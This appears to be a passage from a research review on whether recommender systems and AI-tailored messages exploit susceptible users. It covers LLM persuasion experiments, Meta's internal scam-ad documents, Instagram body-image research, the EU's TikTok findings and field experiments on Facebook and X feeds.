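All this is theory, without measurements of how long gloss lasts in real products. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi gives impulse buying as an example of something platforms can predict. But people often regret an impulse purchase within days, which in the model would be a reason not to sell it. The model also has no competing platform, and its users never work out what the platform is doing. If they did, they could treat any offer other than the most promising-looking product as a warning, and the platform's extra knowledge would be useless. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation would last once people got used to platforms with so much data.

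### Whether tailored messages persuade more

A platform can exploit what it knows about people to choose who sees a message or to tailor the message to them. Researchers have mostly tested tailoring, usually in politics, where people call it microtargeting. The largest recent experiments found that tailoring adds little.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Some of the models had information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by no more than 1 point with any method. Telling a model to focus on facts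 and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages by GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Messages tailored to the reader moved opinions by 4.83 points, and the best general message moved them by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tailoring to nine traits worked no better than tailoring to one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American experiments with about 1,800 people each. They didn't find tailored messages clearly more persuasive than a general one, although they could have detected a difference of 2 points. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that removing personalisation made no difference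 in an experiment by Lin and others on Poland's presidential election.

Other results are more favourable to tailoring:

- In a study by Tappin and others, choosing a political ad according to one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Adding more traits didn't help, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.
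- Salvi and others gave GPT-4 personal information about its opponents in debates, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). El Fraihi and colleagues report that this made it significantly more persuasive.
- *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small advantage for ads that matched the reader's personality. Its simulation suggests that the match would win over about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, though this is based on how persuasive people said the ads were. In later work by some of the same researchers, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues' *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage.
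- In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than general ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worst in both.

Tailoring seems to help a little in some circumstances, but a well-written general message already achieves most of the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one style of prompt, and in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agree that their result doesn't rule out AI making messages more persuasive by personalising them.

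These experiments are less reassuring about a system that chooses who sees a message. El Fraihi and colleagues ran real ads on Meta's platforms in Britain, with text that language models had written for women, men, younger adults or older adults. The tailored text didn't significantly increase engagement, though Meta's testing tool still chose which users within each group saw the ads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. But the text did affect whom Meta's system showed the ad to. In a separate test, the researchers left the audience open and used the same image and link each time. Men made up 63% of the people who saw the ad with no text, but 54% when the text was written for women. Text for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%, while two of the three versions for people over 55 cut their share from 14% to 8%.

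Sellers also get better feedback than political campaigns. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether someone bought a product and keep improving its targeting, whereas reliable data on how people vote are hard to get. A system that learns from purchases may therefore do better than these experiments suggest. But it would get better at predicting who buys, which is different from finding the people whose minds an ad has changed.

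### What a small average can hide

An average gain of 0.43 points could mean, for example, that everyone moved by 0.43 points, that 2% of people moved by 21.5 points and nobody else moved, or that half moved 5 points toward the message while the other half moved 4.14 points away from it. A researcher who knew only the average couldn't tell which had happened.

Small experiments can easily miss a small group. If Argyle and colleagues divided the 1,862 participants in their first experiment evenly among its six conditions, each condition had about 310 people, and a 2% minority would be about six of them. At the same share, Hackenburg and colleagues' 76,977 participants would include about 1,500 such people, but the researchers would need to know which ones to look at.

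Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or older than on younger people.

Such findings need caution, because a researcher who checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" even if there are none. Hackenburg and Margetts also checked gender, education, party, political engagement and religion, and found no significant differences. They cite research suggesting that political messages tend to influence different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. This is evidence against large hidden effects in politics, at least for groups that surveys can identify. It is much weaker evidence about gambling or quick-money offers, where people's circumstances probably matter more and a feed can sort people by thousands of past clicks instead of a few survey answers.

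To find out, researchers could use part of a randomised experiment to predict who will respond most, then check the prediction on the remaining participants. Athey and colleagues did this with their reminders. Students whom their method rated above average gained three to five points more than those it rated below average, but the estimates were noisy even with tens of thousands of students. A large platform has enough users to look for much smaller groups. Because Dan and Erin look the same until the rent is due, it would also have to measure what happens to people after they click.

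## Evidence from platforms: scam advertisements, body-image content and compulsive use

People who click on scam advertisements on Meta's platforms are likely to see more of them. According to internal company documents, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025, this happens because the system that personalises ads tries to match each user's interests. The documents are unusually direct evidence of learned targeting because they come from the company that runs the system.

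### Scam advertisements

In a December 2024 document, Meta staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, counting only ads with clear signs of fraud. That is more than four a day for each user of the company's apps. Another document put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.30 per thousand showings. Meta also projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion.

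Meta's automated systems had already flagged many of the advertisers responsible, but the company banned an advertiser only if those systems estimated the chance of fraud at 95% or more. If the predictions were accurate, about 95 of every 100 advertisers just below the threshold were fraudsters, so Meta left about 19 fraudsters in place for each honest advertiser it spared in that group.

Since 2024, Meta has made likely scammers below the threshold pay more to win an ad auction. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said that these "penalty bids" make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

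Penalty bids may do less to protect the people most at risk. Suppose a scammer bids $10 for a response and the best rival ad is worth 20 cents. Under the usual auction formula, the scam wins for every user whose chance of responding is above 2%. If a penalty makes the bid count for only $5, that threshold rises to 4%. Fewer people see the scam, but those who still do are the most likely to respond.

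Meta also limited how much revenue it would lose to enforcement. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. That was about 4% of the roughly $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from higher-risk scam ads. The team could have removed ads worth more than the limit, because when Meta removes an ad, the next-highest bidder takes its place and the company loses only the difference in price.

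Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That drop may overstate the progress, since people who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users.

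The claim that clicking on scam ads brings more of them doesn't depend on the disputed totals. It is also what one would expect from the auction, where a click raises the estimated action rate for similar ads. But it is unclear how many more a click brings, and a click doesn't mean the user lost money. Someone who opens an ad for a miracle cure out of curiosity will probably be shown the same ads afterwards as someone who believes in it. The system would respond the same way to a click on a mattress ad.

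Scammers need this kind of help because few people respond to them. To test Meta's checks, Horwitz ran ads offering a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. More than 20,000 users saw the ads, and dozens of them, well under 1%, got in touch.

A platform can only personalise from the ads it accepts, so enforcement matters too. In December 2025, Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that a special team at Meta had cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

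*Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026 and California's Santa Clara County did so in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over such ads. Its complaint includes an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers, and it wants the court to appoint a monitor.

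Two class actions have more to do with targeting. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes one in which three users say that Meta helped to create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency ads. The other, filed by November, alleges that Meta steered victims of crypto scams toward ads for fake recovery services (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). People who have just lost their savings and hope to get them back are susceptible to such an offer. If the plaintiff proves the claim, it would be a much clearer case of a system finding susceptible users than anything in the Reuters documents.

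Meta is fighting these suits. In September it asked a court to dismiss one of them, arguing that its terms of service don't commit it to the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

### Body image on Instagram

Scam ads are against the rules, but Instagram permits most of the posts that worried Meta's researchers in a study of teenagers and body image. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) describes the study, drawing on an internal document.

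During the 2023–2024 school year, the researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. According to the Oman Observer, 223 of them, about one in five, often did. These teenagers saw more than three times as much "eating disorder adjacent content" as the others. The category covered posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or concerned disordered eating or negative body image. Parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta that such material could be harmful.

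If people in both groups viewed the same number of posts on average, the unhappy fifth received more than 40% of this content seen by the whole sample. So exposure was concentrated on the people it seems most likely to hurt, and a company that checked only the average feed would have missed this.

The study is weaker evidence about what caused the concentration. Meta's researchers stressed that it didn't prove Instagram was making users feel worse. They had grouped the teenagers by how they felt after using the app, so some may have been unhappy because of what they saw there. Others may already have been unhappy and lingered on such posts or followed accounts that publish them. Any of these would result in unhappy teenagers seeing more of the content.

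Meta responded to an earlier leak about teenagers and body image by emphasising how many users felt better. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) reported that 50% of American teenage boys in a survey, and 36% of British ones, said they felt better about themselves after using Instagram. On each of twelve issues, including loneliness, anxiety and eating, boys who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. A sizeable minority could still have been worse off. These figures come from different research, so they don't address the later finding that unhappy teenagers see more of this content.

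### The European Commission's case against TikTok

In 2026 the European Commission issued three preliminary findings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, TikTok faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The July finding is about protections on minors' accounts, and the other two are about how the app holds people's attention.

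The first of those two, dated 6 February, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new content shifts users into "autopilot mode", which is close to the impulsive side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. It accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It adds that the app's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

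The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommender and adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night. It relied on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, a review of the research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction.

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November concerns how TikTok ranks content. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls this the "rabbit hole effect" and considers it harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It accuses TikTok of failing both to assess the risk properly and to reduce it.

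*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) adds detail from a briefing by officials. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". The officials said such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition.

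A ranking formula like X's scores posts one at a time, and moderators judge them the same way, so both would easily miss harm that builds up over many posts. If the hundredth dieting video is worse for someone than the first, neither the score nor the moderator's decision will reflect that unless someone adds a rule about the sequence.

TikTok has such rules, which it calls "dispersion", but the Commission says they are ineffective. It also says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The public accounts don't explain why. The rules may be too weak, since a ban on showing two videos on a sensitive subject in a row would still allow 150 of them in a session of 300. Completed views may also far outnumber presses of "not interested". If someone watches 200 dieting videos to the end and presses the button on five, the record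 contains 40 signs of interest for each sign of dislike.

As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. This would at least partly replace revealed preferences with stated ones. Officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They also said other platforms push users into rabbit holes.

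TikTok had not replied when Martin published. Three days later, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the company disputes the findings, but Bot Mutiny is a small news site and got the denial second-hand.

The Commission's account supports the claim that the feed shows more distressing content to users who show interest in it. Officials said they didn't need access to the exact algorithm to establish this, which is plausible, since testers can observe what a feed does by using it. But they are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Until TikTok's reply and the final decision are public, outsiders can't judge how strong the effect is or how many users it reaches.

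### Compulsive use

Some people may suffer more than others from a feed that treats everyone alike. *Quantifying the Engagement Trap* (Lex, 2026) compared the experiences of 302 people with and without ADHD, a disorder that can impair impulse control and time management. Both groups found the short videos recommended by platforms relevant, but participants with ADHD reported significantly more "time blindness" (losing track of how long they had been watching), regret afterwards and emotional distress.

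The researchers call this an "engagement trap". idw's *Short-Video Algorithms as a Digital Trap for People with ADHD* (2026) describes it as a feed that people find highly relevant but struggle to leave. A system can create this trap without predicting who has ADHD. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the same items might hook most users half the time, but someone with weaker impulse control three quarters of the time. That person would watch five items per session instead of three and get a third of the benefit.

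People who find it hard to stop also have more influence on what the system learns. If everyone opens the app equally often, but one user in ten watches five items per session and the rest watch three, that tenth supplies about 16% of the viewing records. A recommender trained on those records will slightly favor whatever keeps those users watching.

The survey doesn't test any of this directly. Its participants came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and they described their own experiences, so the results depend on memory and on how harshly people judge themselves. Someone with ADHD may also lose track of time during an evening of computer games and regret it afterwards. To find out how much the recommender adds, researchers would have to give the same people a different feed and record when they stop.

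Other research on short videos has similar weaknesses. A team at the University of Bayreuth reviewed 42 studies and repeatedly found links between short-video use and attention problems, anxiety, depression, weaker self-regulation and addiction-like patterns. Marlene Ebster, the lead author, told DW that there was still too little evidence to conclude that the platforms cause "brainrot" or extreme dopamine effects. In a university press release, the team called for more experiments and for studies that follow people over time (Opel, 2026).

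Gambling should be a good place to look for learned targeting, because some people are far more susceptible than others and betting companies record how much each customer loses. Meta's documents contain little about gambling. The 10.1% estimate includes illegal gambling, and staff found ads for illegal online casinos in a sample of Chinese ads in May 2025. In 2025 a Meta employee began issuing a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser that drew the most user complaints about scams. One account named in these reports was still running ads for unlicensed casinos more than six months later, and Meta removed it only after Reuters asked about it.

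These details show how many casino ads got through, but little about who saw them. If Meta's system treats a click on a casino ad the same way as a click on a scam ad, people who gamble compulsively will see more casino ads than other people. Checking this would require comparing records of who was shown the ads with records of gambling losses, which different companies hold. Licensed betting companies differ because they can advertise openly and choose an audience from their own customer lists.

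### The feed's part and the user's part

When susceptible people see more of a harmful kind of content, the system may have sought them out, they may have sought out the content, or both. Suppose a survey like Instagram's finds that the content makes up 9% of what unhappy teenagers see and 3% of what others see. Here is what the unhappy teenagers might have seen if the app had simply shown them posts from the accounts they follow, in order of date (the numbers are invented):

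| Explanation | Feed in order of date | Ranked feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system seeks out the teenagers | 3% | 9% |
| The teenagers seek out the content | 9% | 9% |
| Both | 5% | 9% |

The survey covers only the last column, which is the same in every row. Switching to a chronological feed would remove all of the difference between the two groups in the first case, none in the second and two thirds in the third. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the accounts people follow partly reflect the app's earlier recommendations.

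The scam documents come closest to separating users' own searching from the system's targeting, because they show that the user clicks first and the system then shows more scam ads. Both seem to play a part, though the system supplies these ads on a scale that no user could have asked for. But a person who clicks on one get-rich-quick offer might well have gone looking for others, so some of the extra clicks would probably have happened anyway. The ADHD survey's results could arise without either searching or targeting, since people with and without ADHD could be watching much the same videos.

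In the Instagram study, the content may also have come first and made the teenagers unhappy. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure people's mood before they see the content and then vary the feed at random.

TikTok may already have run something close to this experiment. The company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users, according to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin summarises. One user in that group, a 16-year-old boy whose feed had shown him a run of videos about sadness and suicide, killed himself in February 2022. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from the company. One death can't show what the changes would have prevented. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how much less of this content people watch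 when the feed stops supplying it in long runs, and whether those who had watched the most look for it themselves.

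## Field experiments on what feeds do to beliefs

A feed can affect what people see, how they feel and what they believe, but a change in one doesn't always lead to a change in the next. For example, someone whose feed fills up with posts about a crooked mayor may be angry all evening and still vote the way they always have. To separate these effects, researchers can change the feed for a random group of users and survey everyone afterwards. They can also audit a feed by comparing what it shows with what another ranking would have shown the same person. An audit can record what people see and how they react at the time, but not whether their beliefs change permanently.

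Most of the large studies concern American politics, so they are a better test of claims about political bias than of claims about gamblers or unhappy teenagers.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The rest kept the usual ranked feed. According to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*, the experiment ran around the US election, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with about 40,000 volunteers.

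People used the platforms less when their feeds were chronological. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants with ranked feeds spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user, and those with chronological feeds 37% more. That is about a fifth less time. (Inquirer Technology puts the difference at about half, perhaps because 37 is about half of 73.)

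The content changed too. The ranked column below shows the average shares the team reported, and the chronological column follows from the changes it measured:

| Share of the feed | Ranked | Chronological |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political content, Facebook | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content, Facebook | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Political content, Instagram | 5.3% | 5.6% |
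| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Facebook's ranking is mixed evidence for the claim that ranking drifts toward content that exploits people's biases. It favoured uncivil content and showed users less from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, but it also showed them less from sources that spread falsehoods.

Despite these differences, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's opinions on issues, their affective polarization or their political knowledge.

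In one of two other Facebook experiments from the same project, removing reshared posts from people's feeds cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It didn't significantly affect polarization, but people knew less about the news, because reliable news also spreads through reshares.

The other experiment tests more directly whether agreeable content reinforces beliefs. The median Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. When the researchers reduced the like-minded share for three months, they found no measurable effect on affective polarization, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates or belief in false claims.

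*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found that removing political ads from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the election also had no detectable effects. Most presidential ads went to the parties' own supporters, and many asked for money. Campaigns that target likely donors aren't looking for people whose minds they can change, so the experiment is weak evidence about what targeting could do if campaigns used it for persuasion.

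### A dispute over the comparison group

Meta was changing the ranked feed while Guess and colleagues were running their experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they didn't report these changes.

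Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. They argue that readers may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut that share by 24% for the whole three months, and only in the ranked feed, the difference without them would have been roughly 22%. The measures probably affected only the second half of the experiment, so the true difference is likely between 22% and 40.9%. Facebook's ordinary ranking may still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by less than the published 40.9%.

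The dispute doesn't explain the lack of any effect on beliefs. If anything, the emergency measures widened the gap between the two groups' exposure to untrustworthy content, and their attitudes still didn't diverge. But the measures may also have made the ranked feed calmer in other ways, which would have hidden some of its usual effects. The public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

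### The heaviest consumers of untrustworthy content

A small group of people see far more content from untrustworthy sources than an average like 2.6% suggests. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, measured exposure for every active adult user in the United States. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, reports that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw. But 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of all the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, or nearly 6 million accounts, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

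As with the Instagram survey of teenagers, these figures don't show whether the feed sought out these people or they sought out the content.

The researchers also ran an experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months around the election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half the participants, which cut their exposure to those sources by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization and trust in the media.

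They found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, but those estimates are less precise. If the most exposed 2.5% of users made up the same share of the 16,000 participants, there would be about 200 of them in each half of the experiment. With groups of that size, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, compared with about 0.04 for the full halves of 8,000. So the experiment is good evidence that the average user's beliefs didn't change, but an effect on the most exposed users could be several times larger than the smallest one detectable in the full sample and still be missed.

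Rizoiu calls it good science but lists several reasons not to read too much into it:

- The treatment was small. It removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.
- A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice. For COVID vaccines, one estimate is that misleading posts nobody had flagged had 46 times the total impact of the flagged ones.
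- Meta's emergency measures had already removed some of the same content from everyone's feed.
- People who volunteer for such a study may differ from those who don't.

Repeating the experiment in the United States would now be difficult, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

Other research on false beliefs is also mixed. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media, and that a survey that followed Americans through 2016 found no clear relation between Facebook use and political misperceptions.

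### Asking users what they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the audit that found extra anger in Twitter's ranked feed, also measured the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

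Besides expressing more anger, the ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier, by 0.12.

People valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall (+0.06 standard deviations) but valued the political ones slightly less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so in politics the company was getting more of people's time by showing them tweets they valued less.

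Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked timeline, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. The new timeline contained less hostility toward the reader's own side than the engagement-ranked one, and about as much toward the other side.

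Users seem to have seen more angry posts, including from political opponents, when Twitter ranked by clicks, while users who were asked for their considered preferences chose more posts they agreed with. This complicates the claim that clicks push feeds toward confirmation. In the audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, more deliberate choices instead reduced favouritism by race and religion. Perhaps people are ashamed of preferring their own race but not their own party.

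The third timeline was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked because it predicted users would engage with them. With a larger pool, people might have asked for more polite disagreement.

The same gap appears outside politics and Twitter. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt the second kind was a better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for a service that offered it and to use that service again.

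These studies record how people judge content soon after seeing it. Readers in the Twitter audit felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading a tweet, but that feeling might not last until the next day.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed makes many changes at once, some of which may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content, hostile political posts on X.

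Researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

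The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the researchers left every feed unchanged. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others, and compared each group with its own control group. Moving the posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%, and adding more increased it by 23%.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
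| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these are on scales from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after the experiment, which were about two degrees, to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States. The estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of showing people fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and the researchers didn't measure how long the change in warmth lasted.

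Even so, changing a feed for a week did affect how people felt about their opponents, which three months of chronological order on Facebook had not done. The size of the change in content may be part of the reason. Piccardi and colleagues moved nearly 10% of the feed out of the way, while on Facebook the drop in uncivil content was about 1.4% of the feed. (The two categories have different definitions, so this is only a rough comparison.)

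The experiment supports the claim that ranking can worsen hostility, but it doesn't show that X's ranking promotes posts because they are hostile. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, so X might promote hostile posts mainly because they are political. Likes, reposts and time on the site didn't change significantly in either direction, so X might be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement.

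Piccardi and colleagues also looked for differences between groups, including the two parties, and found no significant ones. This is some evidence against the idea that an especially susceptible minority accounted for the whole effect, though with 1,256 people they could have detected only fairly large differences.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it, but not what the feed did to them when they first got it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both, because X lets people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed.

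They recruited American users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one. The figures below are differences in percentage points from similar people who didn't have to switch:

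| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, but switching it off had no statistically significant effects. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither change affected party identification or affective polarization.

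The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%), more from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer from news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who got the ranked feed for the first time began following conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back. By the end, even their chronological feeds had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

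Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain the results on Facebook and Instagram. If a ranked feed has already influenced whom someone follows, a chronological feed will keep showing posts by the same people. It could also explain why some experiments in which people left Facebook altogether found political effects. Leaving reduced polarization in a 2018 experiment and appeared to reduce support for Trump in a 2020 one, though the 2020 result didn't meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

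Another possible explanation is that most people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the ranked feed is the default, and people who make that choice may react differently to a ranked feed. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics made little difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality.

The experiment provides mixed evidence on whether the algorithm reinforces bias. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, including Democrats, which a system that only confirmed people's views would not do. But it boosted activists from the user's own side more than those from the other side. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but the pattern suggests that a feed can influence receptive people without picking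 them out, by showing much the same thing to everyone.

The effects may also be specific to X in 2023, under an owner with strong political views. The researchers could not tell whether X changed its algorithm during the experiment.

### Replies that bring more of the same

In September and October 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 X users how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, were to them. They then used a language model to identify which values the posts in the users' feeds expressed. Their study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), is behind the reports about "ragebait", but it measured values instead of anger and wasn't an experiment.

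The researchers compared rankings of the values using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.30 between people's own values and those in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 between people's own values and those the algorithm promoted. So people mostly followed accounts that shared their values, and the algorithm tended to pick the posts that fitted those values less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

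Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. But if a reply counted for 27 points, in line with Twitter's 2023 code, and every other action counted for one, replies would supply about two thirds of the points.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The researchers analysed 961 engagement events from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those events were replies, that's about 65 replies. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the study was observational and that explaining the difference between the parties would take more research.

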